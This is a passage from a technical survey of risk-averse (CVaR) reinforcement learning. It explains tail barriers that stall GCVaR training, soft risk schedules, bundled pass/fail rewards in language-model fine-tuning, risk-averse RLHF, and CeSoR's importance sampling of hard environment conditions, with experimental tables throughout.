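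Canary also has a way to assign blame to single steps. If c_t is the cost at step t and y_t is the total cost before it, the squared total cost (without discounting) is a sum over steps:

C² = Σ_t (c_t² + 2 y_t c_t)

With the running total y_t added to the state, a critic can predict this sum like any other total of per-step costs.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run fast on a limited battery. PointGoal is a navigation task with hazardous areas, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. The permitted violation rate was 2%, and each method had 30 training runs per task. PPO is a standard method without a constraint, and CPO constrains the counted violations. CPPO enforces a CVaR constraint with a multiplier, whereas CVaR-CPO learns the distribution of costs with a critic and, like CPO and Canary, limits how far each update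 can change the policy. Each table cell gives the violation rate, the share of runs within the 2% limit, and the reward, all from the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
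| CPO | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, though on PointGoal CVaR-CPO kept just as many runs within the limit and earned more reward on average. The multiplier method did badly even though it was the only one whose settings the researchers tuned. On IcyLake, all 12 settings they tried gave violation rates between 32% and 37%, and raising the multiplier to its maximum changed nothing. On EcoAnt, responding more strongly to violations lowered the violation rate to about twice the permitted rate, but an even stronger response made training unstable and the reward collapsed.

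Canary's safety reduces its reward. On EcoAnt it incurred only a tenth of the permitted violations, and on IcyLake it earned a reward of 0.67, while CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 with an average violation rate right at the limit. The bound can also rule out every available policy even when some would meet the original limit.

The guarantee also did not cover most of the final policies. In the median run, the limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. Most of these policies still kept violations below 2%, because their cost distributions were much milder than the worst case Cantelli's inequality allows. But the distributions were far from normal. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give violation rates of about one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal, whereas the measured rates were 0.2%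 and 1.1%.

Canary's advantage in sample size disappears when costs are rare. If at most a fraction α of episodes have any cost, the mean and variance depend on the same few episodes as CVaR. An example is a robot that incurs no cost until it breaks.

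## How training stops when the worst episodes all look alike

Noise slows training, but with enough data the learner can still recover the true gradient. The problem is worse when the true gradient is zero even though the policy is bad and every batch contains better behaviour. This happens when more than a fraction α of episodes end with the same low return. Failing slightly less often then doesn't change CVaR, because the worst fraction α of episodes are still all failures.

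### Tail barriers

Greenberg and colleagues call this situation a tail barrier. A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns all have the same value, so that q_u = q_β for every u from 0 to β. Suppose an agent in the maze never goes near the guard. In 90% of episodes it also stays away from the goal and gets a return of −32, and in the other 10% it takes the long path and gets a return of 2. This policy has a 0.9-tail barrier at −32.

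With α = 5%, the GCVaR gradient for this policy is zero. A batch of 400 episodes contains about 360 returns of −32, so the 20th worst return, the empirical quantile q̂, is −32. Each episode in the tail has weight (R − q̂)/(αN) = 0. The long-path episodes are above the quantile, so their weight is zero too.

The estimator isn't making a mistake here. If w is the probability of staying away and the agent takes the long path otherwise, the 5% CVaR is

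CVaR = −32 if w ≥ 5%

CVaR = 2 − 680w if w < 5%

The mean return is 2 − 34w for every w. Reducing w from 90% to 10% raises the mean from −28.6 to −1.4 but leaves the CVaR at −32. The CVaR's entire 34-point rise happens as w falls from 5% to zero, where it climbs 20 times as steeply as the mean.

On the flat part of this curve, the true gradient is zero, so an unbiased estimator averages to zero however large the batch is. Techniques that reduce variance without changing the expected gradient don't help either, though they could help a lot if the gradient were small but not zero. GCVaR's convergence proof doesn't rule out getting stuck here, because it assumes continuous returns and guarantees only a local optimum, which every policy on the flat part already is.

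### The chance of escape

GCVaR is slightly biased, so it can leave the plateau by luck. If a batch happens to contain fewer than αN episodes from the barrier, q̂ lands above the barrier. The barrier episodes then have negative weights, and the update makes them less likely. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues bounds the probability that this happens at least once in n updates, starting from a policy with a β-tail barrier wider than α:

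P(escape within n updates) ≤ n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The proof has three steps.

1. On average, at most a fraction 1 − β of a batch has returns above the barrier. For q̂ to land above it, more than 1 − α of the batch must do so. The fraction in the batch must therefore exceed its expected value by more than β − α.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded variables can stray from its expected value. Here it gives a probability of at most exp(−2N(β − α)²) for one batch.
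3. In all other batches the gradient is zero, so the policy doesn't change and the next batch comes from the same distribution. The same bound applies again, and adding it up over n updates gives the factor n.

For a million updates with N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, the exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, so the bound is 10⁶ × e^(−32), or about 10⁻⁸. The true probability is far smaller, because a batch has 100 barrier episodes on average and escape requires 19 or fewer, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁴ per batch.

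Since N is in the exponent, larger batches make escape less likely. With 40 episodes per batch, q̂ is the second-worst return, and about one batch in 7,000 has fewer than two barrier episodes, so the learner would get a nonzero gradient once every few thousand updates. The width of the barrier matters just as much. If β is 6% instead of 25%, q̂ is above the barrier in about one batch in six even with 400 episodes, and the learner should escape quickly.

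In the theorem, "escape" means one useful update. If the barrier is wide, a single update barely narrows it, and training stalls again until another batch happens to produce a useful update.

Greenberg and colleagues use the term "blindness to success" for the persistent failure to escape a tail barrier. GCVaR ignores good episodes whatever the distribution of returns, but it can usually still learn from differences among the bad ones. At a tail barrier the bad episodes don't differ, so GCVaR can't learn from them either.

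### How the agent walks into the barrier

A barrier can exist from the start of training. Luo and colleagues plot the return quantiles of a random policy in their version of the maze, and the left end of the curve is flat because every episode that reaches neither the goal nor the risky square has the same low return. In the original maze, the agent starts with a useful gradient and creates the barrier by following it.

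Suppose the policy is a softmax over three complete strategies, with a 70% chance of the short path, 10% of the long path and 20% of staying away. Short-path episodes return less than −32 only if a guard takes more than 42 points, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 × e^(−42/32) ≈ 3.8%. The next 20% of returns are exactly −32, so the 5% quantile is −32, and only those 3.8% of episodes have any weight. They fall below −32 by an average of 32 points, so the CVaR is −32 − 32 × 0.038/0.05 ≈ −56.

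Each of the three strategies has its own parameter, called a logit. The score of a short-path episode is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the short path's logit, −0.1 for the long path's and −0.2 for staying away. Multiplying by −32 × 0.038/0.05 ≈ −24.1 gives the gradient of the CVaR:

- short path: −7.2
- long path: +2.4
- staying away: +4.8

The update raises staying away twice as much as the long path because staying away is already twice as likely. Their returns, −32 for staying away and 2 for the long path, don't affect this. The ordinary policy gradient uses those returns, and at the same point its values are +5.1 for the short path, +0.6 for the long path and −5.7 for staying away.

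The more likely staying away becomes, the more it gains from the next update. The table shows the results of following the exact gradient in very small steps. Its last column gives the average number of episodes with nonzero weight in a batch of 400.

| Short path | Long path | Staying away | Episodes with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 15 |
| 42% | 16% | 42% | 9 |
| 23% | 17% | 60% | 5 |
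| 7% | 13% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2% | 9% | 89% | 0.4 |

The long path becomes more likely at first, only because the short path becomes less likely, and then staying away replaces the long path. By the last row, only about one batch in three contains an episode with nonzero weight. Once the policy no longer takes the short path at all, the gradient is exactly zero. Meanwhile, the CVaR has risen from −56 to −33, so a designer who watches only the objective would see steady progress that levels off.

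### The training run in the Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues trained GCVaR on the full maze for 250 updates of 400 episodes each, at α = 5%. The agent chose individual moves rather than whole strategies, but training followed a similar course. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short path and about 10% by the long one. As GCVaR learned to avoid the short path, the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch, but none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%.

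After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches contained only episodes that reached neither the guard nor the goal. By the 30th batch, such episodes made up about 90% of the total. During training, the agent sampled its moves from the policy's probabilities, so it still occasionally reached the goal. In the final tests, it always made the most probable move, and both its mean return and its CVaR were −32.

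Mead and colleagues point out that the excluded episodes reflect both good decisions and good luck. In the maze, the highest returns come from short-path episodes without a guard, so simply adding the best episodes back would favour the short path.

Three standard adjustments didn't help.

Greenberg and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adds momentum by combining each gradient with a running average of earlier ones. The policy therefore kept moving for a while after the gradient reached zero, which the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't allow for. But the earlier gradients had pushed the policy towards the behaviour that created the barrier, so momentum carried it further in that direction.

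A risk-neutral start, which means training with the ordinary policy gradient before switching to GCVaR, teaches the agent the short path. This might work in the softmax over three strategies, because the ordinary gradient lowers the probability of staying away much faster than that of the long path. In the full maze, the long path takes many correct moves in sequence, and an agent that has learned the short path almost never completes it. When GCVaR later drives the agent away from the guard, there are almost no long-path episodes to learn from. The risk-neutral start worked better in the Tetris experiment because cautious play there was only slightly different from ordinary good play.

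**Larger batches.** These contain more long-path episodes, but also proportionally more failures, so the worst 5% looks the same.

Greenberg and colleagues also tried distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of future returns for each state and action. A policy can then choose the action with the best CVaR. They used QR-DQN, which represents each distribution by a set of quantiles. One variant trained as usual and applied CVaR only when choosing actions in the final test, while the other also applied it during training.

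| Method | Mean return | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, risk-neutral | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in testing only | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and testing | −32 | −32 |

The test-only variant fails because its distributions describe an agent that acts in a risk-neutral way after the current step, and the agent no longer does. The full variant has consistent distributions but still evaluates actions by their lowest returns, and it reached exactly the same result as GCVaR. CeSoR, which combines a gradual risk schedule with oversampling of hard conditions, found a better policy, with a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −7.

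These results show that the failure also occurs outside policy gradient methods, though blindness to success may not be its only cause. Static CVaR can't be split into a CVaR problem for each step, so the distributional agents may also have been optimizing the wrong objective, a problem Luo and colleagues note in such methods.

### Nearly flat tails

Theorem 1 requires exactly equal returns. Suppose instead that staying away returns −32 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and that the agent again stays away in 90% of episodes and takes the long path in 10%. The worst 5% are now the episodes of staying away with the lowest noise values. Their average shortfall is 0.043 points, and each has a score of 0.1, so the gradient with respect to the logit of staying away is about −0.004. This has the right sign, but it is about 6,000 times smaller than the gradient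 of −26 when the agent stays away in only 4% of episodes.

So with continuous returns, the plateau has a slight slope that a learner can in principle follow. Adam helps by dividing each step by the typical size of recent gradients, but this doesn't make the step's direction more accurate. In an episode with hundreds of moves, the update would penalize moves almost arbitrarily, based on small random differences between failures, and finding the direction towards the goal could take very many episodes.

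Experiments by Luo and Delage are consistent with this explanation. They ran plain GCVaR ten times on each of three tasks. In a maze with a flat tail, it didn't learn a reasonable policy. The other two tasks were landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, with random noise added to the reward for risky behaviour. GCVaR learned on both, but more slowly than newer methods. The maze result can't be due to the barrier alone, because with 20 episodes per update and α = 10%, only one episode could carry any weight.

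Continuous rewards don't always prevent a barrier, because the agent may have an action with a guaranteed outcome. Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, trained agents with α = 20% to decide when to exercise a financial option. The option pays the amount by which the most expensive of several assets exceeds 100, or nothing if none does, and the agent has ten chances to exercise it. Later payoffs vary almost continuously, but all assets start at the same known price. If that price is 110, exercising immediately always pays exactly 10, so a policy that always does this has a barrier covering every episode.

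In 13 of 120 runs across 12 versions of the task, plain GCVaR collapsed to exercising the option almost immediately. In the worst version, with 20 assets and a starting price of 110, this happened in three of ten runs. GCVaR's average CVaR there was 32.2, about what seven good runs and three that earned 10 would produce. The best method averaged 42.0. In the four versions without a collapse, GCVaR came within about 0.4% of the best method.

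So whether a run fails depends on chance early in training, which makes the problem easy to miss in an experiment with only one or two runs. The barrier may not fully explain the failure here either. Jeong and Hong prove that the gradient can also vanish when a policy of this type becomes nearly deterministic, whatever the returns.

### Pass/fail rewards

Some tasks have only two outcomes, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the failure rate is f, the worst fraction α contains only failures whenever f is at least α. Otherwise it contains all the failures and fills up with successes:

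CVaR = 0 if f ≥ α

CVaR = 1 − f/α if f < α

A failure rate above α is therefore a tail barrier. At α = 5%, an agent gets no gradient until it succeeds in more than 95% of episodes, and by then it has little left to learn.

When the failure rate f is below α, the gradient of the CVaR is −∇f/α, which has the same direction as the gradient of the mean success rate, −∇f. With pass/fail rewards, CVaR therefore only multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1/α or, at higher failure rates, removes it.

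Pass/fail rewards are common when training language models on mathematics and programming, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. A widely used method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the score by the result, called the advantage. If all the answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

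If the model solves a question 2% of the time, a group of ten answers will be all wrong 82% of the time. This resembles a tail barrier, but more data can fix it, because the true gradient of the success rate isn't zero and a group of 200 answers would nearly always contain a correct one. Under a CVaR objective with α = 5%, 200 answers would be no better than ten.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) responds to sparse pass/fail signals by scoring answers in bundles. It takes five questions, generates ten answers to each, and shuffles the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5.

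Bundling questions narrows the barrier. If the model fails each question independently with probability f, a bundle of B questions scores zero with probability f^B. At a failure rate of 70%, the share of zeros falls from 70% for single questions to 17% for bundles of five. A CVaR objective at α = 20% would then have a gradient, but at α = 5% it would need bundles of nine.

The objective in RiskPO isn't pure CVaR. It gives the worst 20% of bundles a weight of 1.5 and the middle 60% a weight of 1, and ignores the best 20%. Suppose the 20% quantile of the bundle scores is 2 and the 80% quantile is 4. The formula then gives these advantages, which apply to all five answers in a bundle:

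| Correct answers in the bundle | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 |

As with GCVaR's weights, none of these values is positive, so the method never directly reinforces a good bundle. But it distinguishes four levels of failure and uses up to 80% of the data.

Bundling also gives the model a signal on questions where all ten answers are wrong, but this signal is crude because the differences between the ten advantages come entirely from the other four questions in each bundle. They contain no information about which wrong answer was closest. On average, the update makes all the wrong answers less likely and answers the model hasn't tried more likely. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that the model's answers stayed more varied than under GRPO, where variety collapsed early in training.

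On six sets of difficult mathematics problems, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters solved an average of 46.7% at the first attempt when trained with RiskPO, compared with 43.9% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 40.4% with GRPO itself. Some of these sets are small. The two from the AIME competition have only 30 problems each, and the model solved ten in each with RiskPO, nine and eight with DAPO, and six in each with GRPO. On two easier sets, the averages were 68.3% with RiskPO, 67.8% with DAPO and 66.6% with GRPO.

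The best evidence for bundling is a comparison of bundle sizes on the easier problems. The average was 65.8% without bundles, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten. Without bundles, the risk-averse objective did slightly worse than GRPO. Ren and colleagues attribute this to unstable quantile estimates. Another possible reason, based on the calculation for pass/fail rewards, is that the objective provides no distinct update direction without bundles. With large bundles, too many answers share one advantage.

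Bundling changes what the agent is averse to, because a bundle with one failure and four successes counts as a good result. That is reasonable for a set of exam questions, but for a surgical robot, where each failure matters separately, it would hide the outcomes that CVaR is supposed to control.

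## Starting with the average and tightening the risk level

A tail barrier stops training only if it is wider than the risk level, so a learner can keep its gradient by starting with a larger α. Greenberg and colleagues call this soft risk. Training begins with the ordinary average, and the risk level then falls in a straight line to the target. At step m of M, the learner uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m/(ρM))

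where ρ is the fraction of training after which α′ reaches α. In the maze, α = 5%, M = 250 and ρ = 0.8, so α′ is 52.5% at step 100 and reaches 5% at step 200. The last 50 steps use the target level. Each update is otherwise the same as in GCVaR, with α′ in place of α. Averaged over the whole run, the tail contains 43% of the episodes instead of 5%.

At α′ = 1, the update is almost an ordinary policy gradient, except that it subtracts the best return in the batch instead of the average. For the batch of 20 episodes used earlier, the weights range from −4.05 for the worst episode to 0 for the best, compared with −3.39 to +0.66 for an ordinary policy gradient. The expected update is nearly the same, but the estimate is usually noisier.

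### Why the gradient comes back

Return to the policy that stays away in a fraction w of episodes and otherwise takes the long path. For any α′ above w, the tail contains all the failures and some successes, so

CVaR = 2 − 34w/α′

The slope in w equals the slope of the mean return divided by α′. At w = 90%, the 5% CVaR has no gradient, but at α′ = 95% the gradient is slightly larger than the mean return's.

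The learner then has to narrow the barrier faster than α′ falls. With the maze's schedule, α′ drops below 90% after step 21. If the agent still stays away in 90% of episodes by then, training stalls as before. The agent has until step 168 if the barrier is 20%. Starting at α′ = 1 guarantees only that no barrier is wider than the tail at the beginning.

### How the schedule favours the wrong path

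While α′ is above α, the learner follows the gradient of a different objective, and larger batches don't reduce this bias. The short path has a higher CVaR than the long path at any risk level above 80%, and α′ falls below 80% at about step 42. Until then, soft risk trains the agent to take the short path, which it should eventually avoid.

These early steps can do lasting damage. For the softmax policy that starts with a 70% chance of the short path, 10% of the long path and 20% of staying away, the ordinary gradient raises the short path's logit nine times as fast as the long path's. If the learner follows this gradient in very small steps until the chance of staying away falls to 2%, the chance of the long path falls to about 4% and that of the short path rises to 94%. This removes the barrier, but the learner now explores the long path less than half as often as it did at the start.

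Step 42 is also too optimistic because it compares always taking one path with always taking the other, while a policy gradient only compares the current policy with slightly different ones. The table shows the gradient of the CVaR at α′ for two policies at the fork with two paths. A positive gradient makes the short path more likely.

| Step | α′ | Short path in 50% of episodes | Short path in 95% of episodes |
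|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | +0.4 | +0.08 |
| 50 | 76% | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| 100 | 52.5% | −2.4 | +0.14 |
| 150 | 29% | −4.3 | +0.26 |
| 200 | 5% | −16 | −1.6 |

The 95% policy keeps moving towards the short path until step 162, well after the long path has become the better strategy. At step 100, for example, 76% of its episodes return 10, so the 52.5% quantile is 10. Every long-path episode returns 2, a shortfall of 8, while short-path episodes have an average shortfall of only 6.4, the expected payment to the guard. The optimiser does receive the long-path episodes, but they count as failures because their shortfall is larger than this average.

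With the 50% policy, only 40% of episodes return 10, so the quantile at step 100 is 2. The long path then has no shortfall, and the short path has an average shortfall of 5. The gradient therefore depends on how often the agent still takes the long path. For α′ between about 19% and 80%, always taking the short path is a local optimum even though always taking the long path has a higher CVaR.

Mead and colleagues argue more generally that a policy that starts with the average can get stuck in the risk-neutral optimum if the risk-neutral and risk-averse strategies are very different. They didn't test soft risk, but their own method, return capping, settled on the short path when they set the cap too high.

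In the simplified fork, the agent would still recover because the final gradient of −1.6 is much stronger than the earlier push in the wrong direction, but in the full maze it doesn't recover. Greenberg and colleagues trained one agent with the schedule but without their sampler, which makes costly guards more common during training. Long-path episodes now entered the updates, but the agent still learned the short path. By the time α′ was low enough to penalise that path, the agent had stopped sampling the long one, just as it does after a risk-neutral start. Its best validation CVaR came early in training.

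The sampler without the schedule failed in the same way as GCVaR. Only the combination learned the long path. The researchers repeated the test in a driving game, where the agent follows an erratic car and α is 1%. Each component alone again gave a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the two together.

### What the final phase guarantees

From step ρM on, the objective no longer changes, so the schedule adds no bias. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the remaining bias of the gradient estimate is O(N^−1/2), as for GCVaR, and apply GCVaR's convergence theorem to this phase alone. The theorem holds from any starting point, so the earlier steps can't invalidate it.

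The theorem still requires continuous returns and an indefinitely long final phase, but the maze run has 50 steps left for that phase. The schedule determines which local optimum the policy is near when the final phase begins, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

### An earlier version in robotics

Starting with all episodes is an older idea than soft risk. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained simulated robots to cope with uncertain physics. Each episode used a different random combination of properties such as body mass and ground friction, and the policy learned from the worst fraction ε of episodes. For small ε, training was unstable if this selection began immediately. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that penalising bad episodes so heavily restricts the early exploration needed to find good ones, so they started with ε = 1 and later switched to the target in one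 jump.

To compare risk levels, researchers trained a one-legged hopping robot for 100 iterations on all episodes and then for another 100 at the target risk level, with 240 episodes per iteration. They tested the final policies across a grid of physical properties.

| ε | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 |
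| 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Every run had the same warm-up, so these figures measure the effect of ε, not the schedule. But they suggest why an abrupt switch was good enough. A robot that hops well on average needs only modest changes to hop safely, whereas an agent on the short path would have to learn a different route.

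### The clearest test of a schedule

The best evidence that a schedule prevents collapse comes from Jeong and Hong's option-exercise task, with α = 20%. Their method, DIOS, keeps α′ at 100% for the first quarter of training, lowers it linearly over the next half, and holds it at 20% for the last quarter. It also uses the payoffs at every possible exercise date, not only the one the agent chose. This is possible because exercising an option doesn't affect asset prices.

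Without the schedule, DIOS collapsed to exercising almost immediately in 22 of 120 runs, compared with 13 for plain GCVaR, so the extra payoffs alone didn't solve the problem. In the version with 20 assets and a starting price of 110, all ten runs without the schedule collapsed and earned a CVaR of exactly 10, while runs with the schedule averaged 42.0. In the five versions where no run collapsed, the schedule improved the average CVaR by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

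A second set of 12 versions, in which some assets were more volatile than others, had the same pattern of collapses. The runs with and without the schedule also differed in how they estimated the quantile in the final phase. Those with the schedule used the third-worst return in the batch, and those without it used the fourth-worst. This difference seems too small to explain ten collapses out of ten. The convergence proof for DIOS covers only a fixed risk level, and Jeong and Hong leave convergence under a changing risk level as an open problem.

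The schedule probably works better here than in the maze because the risk-neutral policy is a useful intermediate stage. In the version where every run collapsed, a policy trained only for the average still had a CVaR of 30.6, about three times that of immediate exercise. Tightening the risk level then only had to adjust the timing of exercise. In the maze, the risk-neutral policy has a worse CVaR than staying away.

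A designer can check this before using a schedule by training a risk-neutral policy and measuring its CVaR. A good CVaR doesn't guarantee success, but a very poor one suggests that the schedule will lead the agent through policies that do badly in the worst cases.

### Fine-tuning language models

Language models can produce rare but harmful outputs, so they are a natural application for CVaR. They are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores each response and a policy gradient raises the average score. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduced RA-RLHF, which adds a version of soft risk to RLHF.

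An episode consists of a prompt and the model's continuation. For the first i₀ iterations the learner uses all B episodes in the batch. After that it keeps only the B₀ episodes with the lowest returns, where B₀ is

B × max(α, 1 − (1 − α)(m − i₀)/(ρM − i₀))

rounded up. With i₀ = 0 this is the schedule from the maze. The model also has a head start, because supervised training on positive or non-toxic text comes first. The updates use PPO, with a critic in place of GCVaR's subtracted quantile.

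In one task, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) continued film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. In two others, it continued online text and earned reward for avoiding toxicity. Chaudhary and colleagues measured the average score on the worst prompts. Higher scores are better in every row of the table, but the scales differ between tasks.

| Task and model | Supervised training only | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
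|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between runs. The film review result is less certain, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF. The experiment with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had only one run.

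RA-RLHF also did better than RLHF on easier prompts. This is surprising, because RLHF maximises the average reward and so should score at least as well on average. One explanation is that RA-RLHF moved further from the starting model, which the penalty in RLHF discourages. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, was 47.4 on the film reviews, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. Some of the gain may come from stronger optimisation rather than risk aversion.

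With ρ = 0.95 and 30 initial iterations on the full batch, lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Cutting the initial phase from 30 iterations to one, at α = 40%, raised the reward only slightly, from 1.57 to 1.62. That run still lowered the risk level gradually over 95% of training, so it doesn't show what would happen without a schedule.

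This approach may suit language models because the same behaviour helps on both easy and hard prompts. A model that learns to steer mild reviews towards praise has learned much of what it needs for hostile ones. The worst episodes in a batch also come largely from the worst prompts, which the model doesn't choose.

### Schedules that respond to training

All these schedules depend only on the step count. Greenberg and colleagues describe theirs as a heuristic. They leave an adaptive schedule, which would choose α′ to minimize the probability of blindness to success, to future work, and expect it to need tighter probability bounds than the one in their Theorem 1.

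A simple adaptive rule would measure the share of the batch tied at the lowest return and keep α′ above that share. This would detect the barrier created by staying away, but not a policy stuck on the short path, whose worst returns all differ because the guard takes different amounts. To prevent that, the learner would also need to track whether the agent still tries alternatives.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, do not use the schedule. They draw a random α for each prompt throughout training and give it to the model as an additional input, so that a user can choose the risk level later. A small network predicts the quantile for each prompt and risk level. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, a single model trained this way came close to matching models trained separately for each level.

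Random risk levels are mainly meant to provide flexibility, but they could also help with vanishing gradients. If a small α gives no gradient for some prompt, a larger α may still give one, and the model shares most of its parameters across risk levels. Unlike with a schedule, this signal doesn't disappear late in training. Liu and colleagues define the tail as the worst responses to each prompt, whereas RA-RLHF uses the worst episodes across the whole batch. A hard prompt therefore can't fill the tail by itself, and the model has to improve its worst answers even to easy prompts.

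## Sampling hard environment conditions more often

The risk schedule alone still leads the agent in the maze onto the short path. In CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues therefore combine it with a sampler that makes expensive guards more common during training. The sampler supplies more tail episodes, which provably makes the gradient less noisy. It should also keep the agent cautious about the guard while α′ is still high, but this effect is harder to explain because the standard correction for altered sampling ought to remove it.

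### Importance sampling from the tail

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Suppose the learner wants the average of some quantity H under the distribution P, but draws its episodes from Q. It can correct for this by multiplying each sample by the importance weight w = P/Q:

E_P[H] = Σ_τ P(τ) H(τ) = Σ_τ Q(τ) w(τ) H(τ) = E_Q[w H]

This works for any Q that can produce every episode for which H isn't zero. In the CVaR gradient, H is (R − q) S/α for tail episodes and zero for the rest, so a good Q samples mostly tail episodes.

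Proposition 1 of Greenberg and colleagues covers the ideal case, in which the learner knows q and samples only from the tail. Q is then P/α inside the tail and zero outside it, so every weight equals α. Write g for the true gradient, which is the mean of both estimators. The variances for a single episode are

ordinary sampling: E_P[H²] − g²

tail sampling: E_Q[w² H²] − g² = E_P[w H²] − g² = α E_P[H²] − g²

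The last expression is at most α (E_P[H²] − g²), because αg² is no larger than g². Tail sampling therefore reduces the variance to at most α times its former value, so at α = 5% one batch estimates the gradient at least as precisely as 20 batches drawn without it. In the fork at p = 1/2, with 400 episodes and a known q, the typical error of the gradient falls from 5.0 to 0.8, which reduces the variance by a factor of 39.

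The learner can't do this directly because it must run an episode to find out its return. In the altered version of Tetris from their second experiment, Tamar and colleagues instead made low-return episodes more likely by multiplying the probability of moving to a state s′ by a factor proportional to exp(−ω V(s′)), where V(s′) is a rough estimate of the future return from s′ and ω sets the strength of the effect. This more than doubled the speed of convergence. But the method requires a simulator in which the designer can alter every transition, and an episode's weight is the product of one ratio per step. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently by about 0.05, the weights of 1,000-step games typically vary by a factor of about five in either direction.

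### Separating bad luck from bad actions

An episode can end up in the tail because conditions were hard or because the agent chose badly. A sampler that copied the whole tail would reproduce the bad choices along with the hard conditions, and at a tail barrier it would fill the batch with identical failures. The learner needs episodes with both good and bad actions under hard conditions.

Greenberg and colleagues therefore separate the environment's chance events from the agent's choices. A context C is a set of variables that describe some or all of these events. In the maze, C₁ is 1 if a guard is present and 0 otherwise, C₂ is the size of the payment, and crossing the guarded zone costs C₁ × C₂. The context is drawn from a distribution D_φ with adjustable parameters φ. Here, φ consists of the probability that a guard is present and the average payment, originally φ₀ = (0.2, 32). The sampler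 can change φ, and the agent never sees the context.

The probability of a context and an episode together is

P(C, τ) = D_φ(C) × P(τ | C, π_θ)

Changing φ affects only the first factor, so the importance weight is D_φ₀(C)/D_φ(C). We can compute this weight without knowing the rest of the environment's probabilities.

Hard contexts can help, as the earlier softmax policy shows. It has a 70% chance of taking the short path, 10% of taking the long path and 20% of staying away. If a guard is always present and takes 76.4 points on average, as in the worst 5% of short-path episodes, the short path returns −66.4 on average, staying away −32 and the long path 2. The ordinary policy gradient is then −9.6 for the short path's logit, +5.5 for the long path's and +4.1 for staying away. GCVaR raised the logit for staying away twice as fast as the long path's. Now the long path's logit rises faster,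 even though the policy chooses that path half as often as staying away, because the gradient includes the long path's return.

This calculation leaves out the importance weights, however, and CeSoR includes them.

### The cross-entropy update

The sampler doesn't know in advance which contexts are hard, and the answer can change as the agent learns. CeSoR looks for them with the cross-entropy method, an older technique for simulating rare events. It searches for the parameters φ′ that bring the sampled episodes as close as possible to the tail, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Only the context's part of the probability depends on φ′, so the problem reduces to fitting D_φ′ to the contexts in the tail by weighted maximum likelihood:

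φ* = argmax over φ′ of E[ w × 1{R ≤ q} × log D_φ′(C) ]

where the contexts come from the current D_φ, and 1{R ≤ q} is 1 for tail episodes and 0 for others. For the guard, the solution is the weighted average of C₁ and of C₂ over the selected episodes.

With a small α, a batch contains too few tail episodes for a reliable fit, so the method approaches the tail in stages. One update works as follows:

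1. Draw contexts from D_φ and run an episode in each with the current policy.
2. Compute each weight D_φ₀(C)/D_φ(C).
3. Set the threshold to the higher of two returns, the α-quantile under the original conditions and the β-quantile of the current sample. β is usually 20%.
4. Refit φ to the contexts of all episodes at or below the threshold, using the weights.

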